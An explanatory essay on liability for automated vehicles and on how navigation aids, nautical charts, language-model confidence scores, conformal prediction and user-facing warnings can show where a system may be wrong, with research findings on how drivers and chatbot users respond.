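A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. A low average accident rate may influence what people are entitled to expect, but it isn't a defence. If another person's carelessness helped cause the accident, the manufacturer still owes the victim full compensation. Under that rule, Tesla would have owed all of the roughly $129 million in compensation in the Benavides case, though European courts usually award much less and rarely add punitive damages.

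The directive has a "could not have known" defence. To use it, the manufacturer must prove that the defect was impossible to discover given the "objective state of scientific and technical knowledge", not just that its own engineers didn't know about it.

An English case under the 1985 directive, *A v. National Blood Authority* (2001), shows how narrow this defence can be. Patients had caught hepatitis C from transfusions. The blood authorities knew that some bags were infected, but at first had no test to tell which. The judge rejected the defence because the risk itself was known. By the same reasoning, a robotaxi company that knows its cars sometimes drive into closed lanes couldn't excuse itself by saying it didn't know which car would do it next. The ruling doesn't bind courts in the EU, and some might be more lenient.

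The new directive also narrows the defence. Under the old one, the defence depended on the knowledge available when the product went on the market. Now it also depends on what became discoverable while the manufacturer still controlled the product, for example by sending updates. A company that updates its map every day can't rely only on what could have been known when the app first came out. It can be liable for a faulty update, or for failing to provide one that was needed for safety.

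Countries can also opt out of the defence. Finland and Luxembourg abolished it under the old directive, and Spain did so for food and medicines. The new directive lets countries keep these exclusions, or add new ones for particular types of product if they can show that doing so is proportionate and in the public interest.

### Britain's two conditions

The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 deals with safety before release. The government must write a statement of safety principles, which officials will use when they decide whether to authorise a car to drive itself. The Act sets two aims for that statement:

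- Self-driving cars should be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers.
- Roads in Great Britain should be safer with the cars than without them.

The second aim is a version of the "better than the status quo" argument, but the first is much stricter. A car 10% safer than the average driver could make the roads safer and still be well below the standard of a careful driver.

A car with one dangerous habit could still meet both aims if it were safe enough otherwise. The Act partly deals with this by also requiring an acceptably low risk of breaking traffic laws, so a car that regularly ran red lights could fail even if it rarely hurt anyone.

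In 2025 the government asked for evidence on what the statement should contain, including how to define a careful and competent driver. It planned to have the whole Act in force in the second half of 2027. If the statement looks only at total crashes, officials could approve a car that puts some groups at greater risk. They would be more likely to notice that risk if the statement required separate evidence for children, road workers and other groups.

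The Act also addresses two of the problems in the Benavides and Cruise cases. Marketing a car in a way that is likely to make drivers think it can drive itself is an offence if the car isn't authorised to do so. Companies and senior managers can be prosecuted for withholding safety information from regulators or giving them false information.

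## How can a system show where it may be wrong?

Tesla's manual contained several pages of warnings, but a warning that applies to every trip can't help a driver tell a dangerous stretch of road from an ordinary one. Pilots and sailors have worked with imperfect navigation for decades, partly because they can see when and where not to rely on it.

### Aircraft and satellite navigation

The position from a GPS receiver can be several metres off, and a crew flying through cloud has no way to measure the error. The United States therefore runs the Wide Area Augmentation System (WAAS), and the European Union runs EGNOS, to correct GPS and put a limit on the error that remains. These systems provide what engineers call integrity. The *EGNOS Safety of Life (SoL) Service Definition Document* (2023), from the EU's space agency, EUSPA, defines integrity as the trust that users can place in the information,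 including timely warnings not to use it.

Both systems follow the same steps:

1. Ground stations at precisely known locations measure the errors in the GPS signals.
2. Computers work out corrections, and how far off those corrections might be. Satellites broadcast both to aircraft.
3. The aircraft's receiver corrects its position and calculates two protection levels, one horizontal and one vertical. A protection level is a distance that the remaining error is extremely unlikely to exceed.
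4. The receiver compares each protection level with an alert limit, the largest error that the manoeuvre can tolerate. If either protection level is larger than its limit, the crew can't use the system for that manoeuvre.

The vertical protection level is:

vertical protection level = 5.33 × σ

Here σ is a cautious estimate of the standard deviation of the vertical error. If the errors follow a bell curve, only about one in 10 million is larger than 5.33 standard deviations.

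The alert limit depends on what the aircraft is doing. Over the ocean it is 7.4 km, and the crew must get a warning within five minutes. The limits are much stricter for an approach on which pilots may descend to 200 feet before they have to see the runway:

| Requirement | Approach down to 200 feet |
|---|---|
| Horizontal alert limit | 40 m |
| Vertical alert limit | 35 m |
| Allowed risk of a larger error without a timely warning | 2 in 10 million per approach |
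| Time to warn the crew | 6 seconds |

An airliner on approach descends about 70 feet in six seconds, so a much slower warning could come too late.

The receiver usually passes this test easily. At Albuquerque, New Mexico, the vertical protection level was no more than 27.9 m for 99% of the last three months of 2025, according to the FAA's *Wide Area Augmentation System Performance Analysis Report* (2026). That is below the 35 m limit, so pilots could use the approach. The largest vertical error there was 3.8 m, when the protection level was nearly eight times as large. Since August 2000, the FAA has recorded no case in which the error exceeded the protection level and WAAS failed to correct the problem in time.

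On 10 May 2024, a solar storm disturbed the upper atmosphere, which delays GPS signals. *DR 158* (Wanner, 2024), an FAA technical report, gives the figures for Albuquerque. At 19:12 UTC the vertical protection level rose to 38.6 m, so the approach down to 200 feet was no longer available. Five minutes later the level reached 50.5 m, just above the 50 m limit for a less demanding approach. Both approaches became available again 15 hours later, when the level had fallen to 29 m. Across the contiguous United States, 1,921 airports lost this kind of vertical guidance.

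WAAS withdrew vertical guidance because it could no longer guarantee that positions were accurate enough, which it was designed to do even without evidence that any aircraft's position was wrong. Horizontal guidance kept working, so crews had a fallback. On 12 May, for example, three aircraft approaching Thompson, Manitoba, lost vertical guidance, but all completed their approaches without incident.

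The storm hit farmers harder. GPS receivers were off by up to 230 feet, and the farming sector lost more than $500 million, according to *May 2024 solar storm cost $500 million in damages to farmers* (2025). A reliable warning might have prevented some badly placed rows, but it couldn't have prevented the loss of working days.

Regulators tolerate interruptions in these systems more readily than undetected errors. The international standard allows an 8 in a million chance that an approach service will drop out in any 15 seconds. In most of Europe, EUSPA promises only that the chance for EGNOS will be below 500 in a million, about 60 times the standard. Countries may still publish the approaches if they take precautions, but EGNOS gets no similar allowance for undetected errors.

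Pilots also hear about many outages before they take off. In its *Safety of Life for Aviation Service Definition Document* (2024), EUSPA promises at least 72 hours' notice of scheduled outages and notice of unscheduled ones within two hours. A crew that knows in advance can carry extra fuel or choose another airport.

### Nautical charts

A ship's chart can't provide a protection level that changes by the second, because the main danger is a rock or sandbank that surveyors measured badly or never found. Instead, hydrographic offices grade each area of the chart by the quality of its survey. These are the international definitions:

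| Grade | Charted positions accurate to | Depths accurate to | Whole seabed searched? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 5 m + 5% of depth | 0.5 m + 1% of depth | Yes |
| A2 | 20 m | 1 m + 2% of depth | Yes |
| B | 50 m | 1 m + 2% of depth | No |
| C | 500 m | 2 m + 5% of depth | No |
| D | Worse than C | Worse than C | No |
| U | Not assessed | Not assessed | Not assessed |

The accuracy figures apply 95% of the time, so about one depth in 20 may be further off. On electronic charts, six stars mark an A1 area and two mark a D area. Admiralty (2023), the chart publisher of the UK Hydrographic Office, explains that no area gets one star because sailors could mistake a single star for the rock symbol.

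The grades help a navigator decide how much water to leave under the keel. If a ship needs 12 m of water and the chart shows 15 m, it should have 3 m to spare, ignoring tides and waves. The charted depth could be off by 0.65 m in an A1 area, leaving at least 2.35 m, and by 1.3 m in a B area, leaving at least 1.7 m. In a C area it could be off by 2.75 m, leaving as little as 0.25 m, and a rock could be 500 m from where the chart shows it. A careful navigator there would take a deeper channel or wait for the tide.

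Grades A2 and B have the same depth accuracy, but in a B area nobody has searched the whole seabed. A dangerous rock may lie between the lines the survey ship followed, even if every depth on the chart is correct. So the grade depends on how much of the seabed surveyors searched as well as how accurately they measured it. Navigators should treat a U grade as a lack of information, not as a sign that the water is safe.

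These differences are easy to miss when the grades are hidden. The marine electronics writer Ben Ellison describes a chart of Humboldt Bay, California, on which all the depths look equally accurate, even though the last survey of large areas was at least 67 years old. Map apps have the same problem. A private road that nobody has checked for ten years may look as certain as a motorway that thousands of phones travelled along this morning.

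### Calibration

AI systems that learn from examples have no survey grade, so developers often rely on a confidence score. A system is calibrated if its confidence scores match how often it is right. If a calibrated system gives 1,000 answers with 70% confidence, about 700 of them will be right.

Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, tested this on open problems in mathematics. In August 2026 they had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra list 100 problems that it gave itself at least a 50% chance of solving, with a probability for each. After removing the problems that were unclear or that someone had already solved, they compared its forecasts with the results:

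| Stated chance of success | Problems | Average stated chance | Solved | Share solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50–59% | 42 | 53% | 2 | 5% |
| 60–69% | 19 | 62% | 1 | 5% |
| 70–79% | 17 | 72% | 3 | 18% |
| 80–89% | 8 | 83% | 3 | 38% |
| 90–99% | 1 | 90% | 0 | 0% |
| All | 87 | 62% | 9 | 10% |

The model solved nine open problems, which is remarkable, but the forecasts implied that it would solve about 54. If we weight each row by its number of problems, the average gap between the stated and actual rates is 51 percentage points.

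The forecasts were still useful for ranking the problems. When one solved and one unsolved problem were compared at random, the solved one had the higher forecast 71% of the time, compared with 50% for random forecasts. A developer could therefore correct the numbers by treating a forecast of 75% as about 18%. This correction is rough because it is based on only 17 problems, and it can't improve the ranking.

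Forecasting success on unsolved mathematics is unusually hard, and the best models do much better on ordinary questions. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gave 15 models 200 multiple-choice questions and scored their confidence by its squared distance from the outcome, counting a right answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0. Lower scores are better. A wrong answer with 90% confidence scores 0.81, while one with 40% confidence scores 0.16. Someone who guesses among four options and reports 25% confidence scores 0.1875 on average.

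Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview both scored 0.103, about the same as a human volunteer with internet access and a minute per question (0.105). But five of the 15 models did worse than the honest guesser. The worst score, 0.367, came from Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, one of the newest Google models in the test. A developer who switches to a smaller, cheaper model can't assume that its confidence scores will be as good.

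*Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models are overconfident on average, especially on hard tasks, but underconfident on the easiest ones. So reducing every confidence score by the same amount would make the scores for the easiest tasks less accurate, and might not lower the scores for hard tasks enough.

### Refusing to answer

A system abstains when it declines to answer or act because its confidence is below some threshold. If Khaitan and colleagues' model had attempted only the problems for which its estimated chance of success was at least 75%, it would have attempted 17 and solved four. It would have avoided 65 of its 78 failures but lost five of its nine successes. Its success rate would have risen from 10% to 24%, still far below 75%. Developers therefore need to choose the threshold using the actual success rate and the harm from each kind of mistake,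 as a map company would when deciding whether to divert drivers.

Abstention also works only if wrong answers tend to have lower confidence than right ones, and often they don't. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) tested models from six companies, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, on questions where the relevant evidence was hard to find. The models gave 167 wrong answers with a numerical confidence, and 120 of those (72%) had a confidence of about 80% or more, so a rule that blocked every answer below 80% would have stopped only 28% of them.

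Some confidence scores cannot show where a system may be wrong. *Confidently Wrong, Silently So* (2026) examined a language model that runs on people's own devices. Its stated confidence averaged about 99% and was no better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones, so no confidence threshold would help. About 68% of its factual answers were both wrong and highly confident.

In *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026), a small study of a single task, six models guessed which text a teenager had written. For five of them, confidence was either unrelated to being right or higher when the model was wrong. Sending the low-confidence answers to a human reviewer would have meant reviewing the wrong cases. The result may not extend to other tasks, but it is a good reason for developers to test confidence scores on their own task.

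None of the models in *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* declined to answer, but the test gave no credit for declining. If a test gives one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or a refusal, guessing can never lower the score. If the test also deducts nine points for a wrong answer, guessing raises the expected score only when the chance of being right is above 90%. The developer of a medical chatbot could train and test it with such a rule, setting larger penalties for errors that could kill someone.

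### Do driverless cars know when they are unsure?

Robotaxi companies don't appear to publish how often their cars are wrong at each level of confidence, so outsiders have to judge from incidents. These suggest that the cars register their uncertainty only some of the time.

During San Francisco's power cut, each Waymo's request for help from remote staff was sensible on its own, but so many came at once that the staff fell behind. The solar storm likewise closed approaches at nearly 2,000 airports on a single day. A company that plans its fallback for an average day will have too little help on the days when its system is most uncertain.

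The Waymo that drove onto a flooded road had already detected the water, so better detection wouldn't have been enough to prevent that. Another sank into wet concrete it had classified as road, so a confidence threshold probably wouldn't have stopped it.

### Conformal prediction

A system can list several possible answers instead of giving one answer or none. Conformal prediction builds this list so that it contains the truth at a chosen rate. *Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning* (2026) mentions it as a way to calibrate a language model from outside. This is useful because a model's stated confidence is only more generated text. The model has learned how people express confidence, which is not the same as learning how often they are right.

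Consider an app that classifies roads after a storm as open, partly blocked or closed. If the developer wants the list to contain the true state 90% of the time, it can proceed as follows:

1. Choose 99 roads at random, none of them from the model's training data, and have people check their true state.
2. For each road, record the probability that the model gave to the true state.
3. Sort these probabilities from highest to lowest and find the 90th. Let's say it is 15%.
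4. For each new road, list every state to which the model gives a probability of at least 15%.

If the model gives a new road a 97% probability of being open, 2% of being partly blocked and 1% of being closed, the list contains only "open". If the probabilities are 70%, 5% and 25%, the list contains "open" and "closed", and the app should look for another route.

In general, for a chosen error rate α, the guarantee is:

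probability that the list contains the truth ≥ 1 − α

This works because nothing known in advance distinguishes the new road from the 99 checked roads. If we rank all 100 by the probability the model gave to each road's true state, the new road is equally likely to be in any position. It therefore has a 90% chance of being in the top 90, and in that case the list includes its true state.

The guarantee holds even if the model is inaccurate or poorly calibrated, but a bad model produces longer lists. A list of "open, partly blocked or closed" always contains the truth, but it is useless because it rules nothing out.

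The guarantee also applies only to the average over all roads, which can hide a disaster for one kind of road:

| Kind of road | Share of roads | Lists that contain the truth |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary roads | 95% | 94% |
| Roads beside flooded rivers | 5% | 14% |
| All roads | 100% | 90% |

The developer could truthfully promise that 90% of the lists include the right answer, even though the lists nearly always leave it out where drivers are most likely to drown. Similarly, a chatbot's lists could include the right level of urgency for 90% of patients and still leave it out for most people with a slowly worsening asthma attack.

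Users who trust the list only when it contains a single answer can be misled in a similar way. If 80% of the lists have one answer and the other 20% include every possibility, the longer lists always include the right answer. The single answers need to be right only 87.5% of the time for 90% of all lists to include the right answer.

A developer can fix the flooded-road problem by running the procedure separately for roads beside flooded rivers. But each group needs its own checked examples, and the minimum number is:

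n ≥ 1/α − 1

A 90% guarantee needs only nine checked examples, but a 99% guarantee needs 99 and a 99.9% guarantee needs 999. To match the 2-in-10-million risk allowed on an aircraft approach, the developer would need about five million checked examples for each group. The method also can't give a guarantee for a group that nobody has thought of. The guarantee no longer holds if the new roads differ from the checked ones, perhaps because the app has entered a new country.

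Aviation systems like WAAS have to meet their safety requirements even in the worst combination of circumstances that engineers know about or could foresee, according to GPS World. Excellent performance on quiet days can't make up for poor protection during a solar storm. To check that the error bounds hold, engineers use what they know about the physics of the signals, add large margins and keep measuring the errors from the ground, rather than waiting for evidence from millions of bad approaches.

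### What to show a driver

A map app could use any of these methods to identify doubtful parts of a route, but it then has to do something useful with the result. For example, a driver might be heading for a mountain village in December. The shortest route crosses an unpaved pass that the app has mapped only from an aerial photograph taken in June 2019, and no phone has crossed the pass since the first snow.

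A blanket disclaimer would be "Road conditions may differ from the map". The app has at least five better choices:

| Choice | Example | Advantage over the disclaimer |
|---|---|---|
| Mark the doubtful stretch | The last six miles appear as a dashed line | The driver can rely on the rest of the route |
| Give the age and source of the data | "Last checked from an aerial photo, June 2019" | The driver can see that the information is from summer |
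| Ask the user to confirm | "Do you have snow chains?" | The app learns something that affects the route |
| Offer a safer route | "Main road, 25 minutes longer, ploughed today" | The driver has an alternative |
| Decline | "No directions over the pass until someone confirms that it's open" | It protects drivers who ignore warnings |

The disclaimer is true, but it appears on every trip, so it gives the driver no reason to treat this one differently. Suppose one trip in 100,000 involves a dangerous map error. With a disclaimer on every trip, the driver knows only that each trip carries that risk. If the app instead marks one trip in 1,000, and those trips include half of the errors, the risk is 1 in 200 on a marked trip and about 1 in 200,000 on an unmarked one. The driver can then tell which trips are riskier, even though 199 out of 200 marks are false alarms.

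A mark is easy to add and leaves the decision to the driver, but it should appear before the trip as well as on the road. A driver who first sees the dashed line at the foot of the pass, at night and low on fuel, has fewer options than one who saw it at home. Pilots get 72 hours' notice of scheduled outages for much the same reason.

An app can mislead drivers if it shows only the date of the original survey. A motorway mapped in 2015 is probably open if thousands of phones travelled along it this morning. The app should therefore show the latest evidence that the road is usable, and the source of that evidence. A phone signal that crossed a mountain pass an hour ago is good evidence that the pass is open, but not that it's safe for a car without chains, because the phone may have been in a snowplough.

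Asking for confirmation makes sense when the user knows something the app doesn't, such as the height of the truck or whether there is a barrier ahead. A driver at home doesn't know whether the pass is open, so asking "Continue anyway?" would only get the driver's consent. A developer might want that consent for a court case, but it doesn't make the road safer. The answers also have to change what the app does. If the driver has no chains, for example, the app should stop offering the route over the pass.

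When the safer route is much longer, the system should show the driver both routes and explain why they differ, because an extra two hours could matter a great deal to someone taking a patient to hospital.

Refusing to give directions is the strongest choice, and the best one when the app has no recent evidence and a mistake could be fatal. But a driver who gets no directions may open another app or follow an old paper map over the same pass. So the app should refuse only the route over the pass, give directions as far as the last open road, and provide the local road authority's phone number. WAAS did something similar during the solar storm, when it withdrew vertical guidance but kept horizontal guidance.

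The same choices exist in medicine. When asked about a cough, a chatbot could name the two conditions it can't tell apart, ask whether the patient is struggling for breath, and give the number of a nurse line. That would help more than adding "This is not medical advice" to every answer. If the patient can't breathe properly, the chatbot should stop discussing possible causes and tell them to call an ambulance.

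### Errors that leave no sign

An app can warn that it may be wrong only if it has some sign of the problem. A confidence score comes from the system's own data and training, so it can't reflect a fact that is missing from both. If a map record shows a bridge and nothing in the app's data contradicts it, the software may report 99.9% confidence that the bridge is there years after a flood washed it away. Checking a second map won't help if its publisher copied the same government record.

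A vision system that fails to detect a road worker in a yellow vest may have the same problem. It may report an empty road with high confidence, rather than a person with 30% confidence, so a confidence threshold would not flag the error.

In cities, GPS signals bounce off buildings and vehicles, which EUSPA warns can shift a position by a few tens of metres. EGNOS can't correct these errors because they are local and its ground stations are elsewhere. Its safety guarantee is for aircraft with certified receivers, so a driverless car in a narrow street can't simply rely on it.

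A developer needs evidence from outside the system to find errors that the system doesn't flag. Engineers can trust the error bounds in WAAS because they know exactly where its ground stations are and can compare the calculated position with the true one every second. A map company could send people to check a random sample of roads, including roads that its software marks as certain. A clinic could phone some of the patients whom the chatbot confidently told to stay at home.

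The sample has to include confident answers. Suppose a system gives 1,000 answers, 800 of them with high confidence, and 100 of the 1,000 are wrong. If 72 of the errors are among the confident answers, reviewers who check only the other 200 will find 28 errors and may conclude that the confident answers are fine. If they also check 100 confident answers at random, they should find about nine more errors, enough to show that the confidence scores are unreliable.

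An easier precaution, for everything that nobody has had time to check, is to grade data as nautical charts do. A grade of B means that nobody has searched the whole seabed, not that anyone suspects a rock. A map app could grade roads by when someone last drove or inspected them, and a medical chatbot's developer could grade types of patient by how many checked cases it has for each. The bridge at Snow Creek would have had a poor grade even if the software had rated it as certain to be there.

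## Do people act on warnings about uncertainty?

A dashed line on a map or a confidence score in a chat window prevents an accident only if somebody notices it and acts differently. Since at least 2013, researchers have tested whether drivers do this, and more recently they have tested chatbot users. The results are fairly encouraging for drivers but much less so for chatbot users.

### Drivers

In *Improving the Driver–Automation Interaction* (2013), Beller and colleagues put people in a simulated automated car and gave them other tasks to do. Some drivers saw a symbol when the automation was uncertain. When it failed, they had more time left before a collision than drivers who saw no symbol. They also understood better that the car could fail, yet they trusted it more.

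The same year, Helldin and colleagues showed drivers the car's uncertainty as a set of bars. Those drivers took control sooner but trusted the automation less (*Multi-Session User Experience Assessments of Computationally Optimized Automated Vehicle Functionality Visualizations*, 2026). Both displays improved drivers' behavior but had opposite effects on trust, so asking people how much they trust a system is a poor way to judge a warning.

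Warnings also have drawbacks. *Automation transparency* (Kunze et al., 2019) found that an uncertainty display led to safer takeovers but significantly increased drivers' workload. The display also interfered with their other activities, and being free to do those is much of the reason for buying an automated car.

More recent work has looked at what to tell the driver and when. *Designing transparency for automated driving* reports a simulator study of 54 drivers in which lighting inside the cabin showed the car's uncertainty. Adding an explanation significantly shortened drivers' reaction times. Tekkesinoglu and Kunze (2025), in *Investigating factors influencing takeover performance in conditionally automated driving*, gave some of their 60 online participants an early alert before the car asked them to take over. People rated themselves better prepared with the alert, but it only modestly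 reduced the difficulty of switching from another task. Ratings from an online study are weaker evidence than reaction times.

*An Educational Human Machine Interface Providing Request-to-Intervene Trigger and Reason Explanation* (Matsuo, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports a simulator study of 45 people aged 22 to 28 who had never used automated driving. They all read a manual that listed the car's limits, including curves with a radius below 230 m and fog with visibility below 40 m. They then did 13 practice drives, during which the car asked them to take over whenever it reached one of those two limits.

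One group heard only "Take over!" A second group also heard the cause, such as "Sharp curve". A third group heard the cause and then, after they had dealt with the curve and switched the automation back on, a ten-second explanation of why the car couldn't handle it. On the 14th drive, the car approached a sharp curve and gave no warning at all:

| What drivers had heard in practice | Median score on a test of the car's limits | Took over before the automation switched off | Crashed |
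|---|---|---|---|
| "Take over!" | 9 out of 13 | 4 of 15 | 7 of 15 |
| The cause | 12 out of 13 | 5 of 15 | 6 of 15 |
| The cause and, later, the reason | 13 out of 13 | 12 of 15 | 1 of 15 |

The groups were small and the test came straight after the practice, so the benefit on real roads is probably smaller. Everyone had read the manual and nearly half of the first group still crashed, so the manual clearly wasn't enough. The third group had time to listen when they learned where the car fails, and they could use that knowledge when the warning system itself broke down.

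In *From Awareness to Intent*, Wang, He and colleagues (2026) used a simulator with 48 drivers to study what they call silent failures, when the car misses a hazard and gives no alarm. Their windscreen display drew boxes around everything the car had detected, showed the car's planned path, or did both. The boxes improved drivers' awareness of the situation the most, while the planned path increased their trust more.

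A display like this can reveal some errors that a confidence score can't. If the car hasn't detected a pedestrian, it has no low score to report, but a driver can see that the pedestrian has no box. This works only if the driver is watching the road and notices the missing box.

### "I'm not sure, but"

Chatbot users may not pay much attention to how sure an answer sounds. Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *Relying on the Unreliable*, found that people relied heavily on a language model's answers whether or not the wording expressed certainty. The models tested seldom expressed doubt unless asked, even when they were wrong. When they were asked to state their confidence, 47% of their confident answers were wrong. Those models are now old, but newer ones still give many of their wrong answers with high confidence.

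Expressing doubt is useful only if it helps people get more answers right. In a 2023 experiment, 404 people answered eight hard medical questions and could search the internet. Some also got answers from an AI that was right only half the time. People without the AI got 74% right. People with the AI got 64% right when it expressed no doubt, and 73% when it began half of its answers with a phrase like "I'm not sure, but". The less personal "There is uncertainty, but" had a smaller effect, which could have been due to chance.

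So the phrase undid nearly all of the damage the AI had caused, though people would have done just as well without the AI. The phrase appeared with right and wrong answers alike, so it couldn't help people tell which were wrong. It probably helped by making them warier of an unreliable AI. If the AI had been right 95% of the time, the same wariness could have made people less accurate, because their own searches were right only about three-quarters of the time.

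Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) tested more detailed uncertainty displays in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, using similar questions and an AI that was again right half the time. They divided 192 people into four groups. One saw plain answers, and the others saw a single uncertainty score, a score for each reasoning step, or highlighting on the words where the model's uncertainty was highest.

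None of the displays improved accuracy, which was between 62% and 66% in every group. People agreed with the AI 73% of the time when words were highlighted, compared with 67% for plain answers. When each step had a score, they opened the AI's links for 32% of questions instead of 56%, and did fewer searches of their own. They seem to have used the scores as a substitute for checking, which would be reasonable only if the scores were reliable. Villavicencio and colleagues deliberately kept the model's real scores, and such scores are often too high.

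Most of the people interviewed for *When Should I Trust This?* (2026) preferred percentages to labels such as "high" or "low", but several interpreted the same kind of score in conflicting ways during a single interview. A patient deciding whether to take a pill needs to know whether "80%" means that answers like this one are right four times out of five or that four-fifths of this answer is right.

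Developers also have a commercial reason to leave out doubts. Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, had 599 people rate 18 responses each. People were most satisfied with correct answers, then wrong answers, and least satisfied with refusals, even though they could tell that the wrong answers were less accurate. Explaining a refusal helped when refusals were rare, but not when they were frequent. People also rated the AI's other answers no more accurate than those of an AI that never refused.

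Zhou, Hwang and colleagues found a similar bias against uncertainty in the human ratings that developers use to train models. Training a chatbot to please users may therefore teach it not to warn them when it is uncertain.

### Why people stop checking

Automation bias is psychologists' term for accepting a machine's output instead of looking for evidence oneself. The people in the 2023 experiment who did worse with an AI than without one are an example. In Villavicencio and colleagues' study, people who saw plain answers accepted about half of the wrong ones, even though they had a search engine in the same window.

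Checking a good system rarely turns up an error, so people who don't check are not necessarily lazy. Suppose that a map app makes a dangerous error on one trip in 10,000, and that checking a route takes ten seconds. A driver who checks every trip will spend nearly 28 hours checking for each error found. Few people would keep that up, and telling them that the app can make mistakes doesn't make the checks quicker or more likely to find an error.

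As a result, a better system isn't always much safer. Take an invented example in which a system fails once in 1,000 trips and users catch 90% of the failures, so one trip in 10,000 goes wrong. If the developer makes failures ten times rarer, but users relax and catch only 10% of them, 0.9 trips in 10,000 still go wrong. The change in users' behavior cancels almost all of the improvement, so a developer should measure the system and its users together.

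Sometimes people want to check but don't have time. Matsuo and colleagues note that a driver may need about 10 seconds to respond to a request to take over, and another 25 to 30 seconds to regain stable control. At 80 km/h, the speed used in their simulator, a car travels more than 200 m in the first 10 seconds. The last alert in George McGee's Tesla came 1.65 seconds before the crash.

### Disclaimers

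In *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"*, Zhou, Tu and colleagues (2026) tested whether a fuller warning works better than the usual one-line disclaimer. They showed 500 people examples of a chatbot answering health questions. One group saw only a standard disclaimer. The others first went through a series of cards about the risks, some specific to health and some explaining how chatbots produce errors.

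The cards reduced trust by 0.45 standard deviations, so about two-thirds of the disclaimer group trusted chatbots more than the average person who saw the cards did. The health-specific cards reduced trust further. But on average, people who saw the cards were no more confident about when to rely on a chatbot. People who knew more about AI became more confident, while people who don't enjoy analytical thinking became less confident.

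The study didn't measure whether participants used chatbots differently afterwards. They also had to spend at least five seconds on each card and rate its importance, so people who can dismiss a warning with one tap will probably take in much less.

A warning can do harm if it lowers people's trust in a system without improving their judgement about when to rely on it. In the earlier invented example of 1,000 people with a developing emergency, using the chatbot raised the share who got to hospital in time by 30 percentage points compared with no help, and calling a nurse raised it by another 30. If a general warning put off a tenth of the users, 24 fewer of the 800 people with nobody else to ask would get to hospital in time, and only six more of the 200 who could call a nurse would. Referring people to a nurse line wouldn't cause this harm.

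### False alarms

Even a warning that appears only when there is some sign of danger will usually be a false alarm if the danger is rare. Weather forecasters have long worried that people who hear too many false alarms will ignore a real warning.

The strongest evidence for this comes from tornado deaths. In *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, Simmons and Sutter (2009) compared parts of the United States with different false-alarm rates between 1986 and 2004. They estimated that, other things being equal, a tornado would kill 12% to 29% more people and injure 14% to 32% more where the rate was one standard deviation higher. The Christian Science Monitor's *Tornado watchers are missing more storms, giving shorter notice* reports that almost 80% of warnings in Birmingham, Alabama, were false, and that a forecaster there had no doubt that false alarms "killed people" in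 2011.

An experiment described in Insurance Journal's *How ‘Crying Wolf’ in Bad Weather Warnings Erodes Public Compliance* (2015) found a more moderate effect. People decided whether to salt roads against ice, with advice from a computer. One group got 45 recommendations to salt, of which 29 (64%) were false alarms. Another got 56, of which 38 (68%) were false alarms, so only two of the 11 extra recommendations were right. The second group trusted the advice less and was less likely to follow it.

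Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019), in *Cry Wolf Effect?*, found that in the southeastern United States, a county's actual false alarm rate didn't predict whether its residents took shelter. Residents thought the warnings were more accurate than they were. Those who believed false alarms were common were, if anything, more likely to protect themselves. Lim and colleagues concluded that the worry about false alarms making people complacent "may be overblown".

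These findings are hard to reconcile fully. People may not describe their own behaviour accurately, and death counts don't show whether the victims ignored a warning. False alarms probably make people less responsive, but many people keep responding to warnings that are wrong most of the time. This should reassure developers who hesitate to warn anyone until they are certain.

Developers may still lose drivers' attention if they warn too often. In the earlier example of a map app that marks one trip in 1,000 as doubtful, 199 out of 200 marks are false alarms. That rate is far above the 60% to 80% in the weather examples, and nobody knows whether drivers would still pay attention. If the marks cover half of the dangerous errors and 60% of drivers act on them, they protect drivers from 30% of the errors. If the developer marks many more trips and covers 80% of the errors, but only 30% of drivers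 now act, the protection falls to 24%.

The UCL Warning Research Centre's *briefing note false alarms and near misses* (2023) says that transparency can reduce scepticism about both a warning and the agency that issues it. After a false alarm, a map app could tell drivers that the bridge they avoided was open and explain why it had sent them another way.

### Who is responsible after a warning?

In the partly automated cars that Wang and colleagues studied, the driver is responsible for watching the road and dealing with whatever the system misses, including hazards it gives no sign of missing. A company can put that warning in the manual at almost no cost. If drivers then behave exactly as before, the warning may give the company a better defence in court without making the road any safer.

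Developers can reply that users often have information the system lacks. A parent, for example, can hear how badly a child is wheezing. In Matsuo and colleagues' simulator, road signs gave the curvature of each bend, so drivers who had learned the car's limit could tell when they were about to exceed it. It would be foolish to design a system that never prompted users for this kind of help.

But people often lack local knowledge when they need it most. Philip Paxson didn't know the neighbourhood around Snow Creek well, but a resident had told Google about the missing bridge, so the company was in a much better position than he was to prevent the accident.

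A developer that relies on a warning should be able to say what the user knows that it doesn't, or can do that it can't. It should also test whether the warning reduces injuries or dangerous mistakes, as Matsuo and colleagues did by counting crashes. If the developer could remove the danger cheaply, it should do that instead.

### When a warning can be enough

The share of harm that a warning prevents is roughly:

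share of dangerous errors flagged × share of people at risk who get the warning in time × share of those who act on it successfully

If these are 50%, 80% and 50%, the warning prevents 20% of the harm. An app that automatically took a safe detour around the same flagged errors would prevent nearly 50%. If half the people at risk were bystanders, who never see the warning and aren't protected by the driver's response, the warning would prevent only 10%.

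| Danger | Who is at risk? | Can a warning to the user be enough? |
|---|---|---|
| Snow on a mountain pass, flagged before the trip | The driver and passengers | Usually, if there is another road |
| Missing bridge on a dark road | The driver and passengers | No, if the app can easily send them another way |
| Chatbot unsure how urgent an asthma attack is | The patient | Only if it tells the patient what to do, and the patient can reach care |
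| Robotaxi that may enter closed lanes | Passengers and the road crew | No, because the crew never sees it |
| Robotaxi that may pass a stopped school bus | Mainly children | No, for the same reason |

Engineers can try to warn bystanders directly. *Uncertainty on Display* (2025) examines the effects of showing pedestrians how confident a driverless car is. An adult waiting at a crossing might respond to such a signal by letting the car go first. A blind pedestrian can't see it, and a child who runs out from behind a parked SUV won't have time to look.

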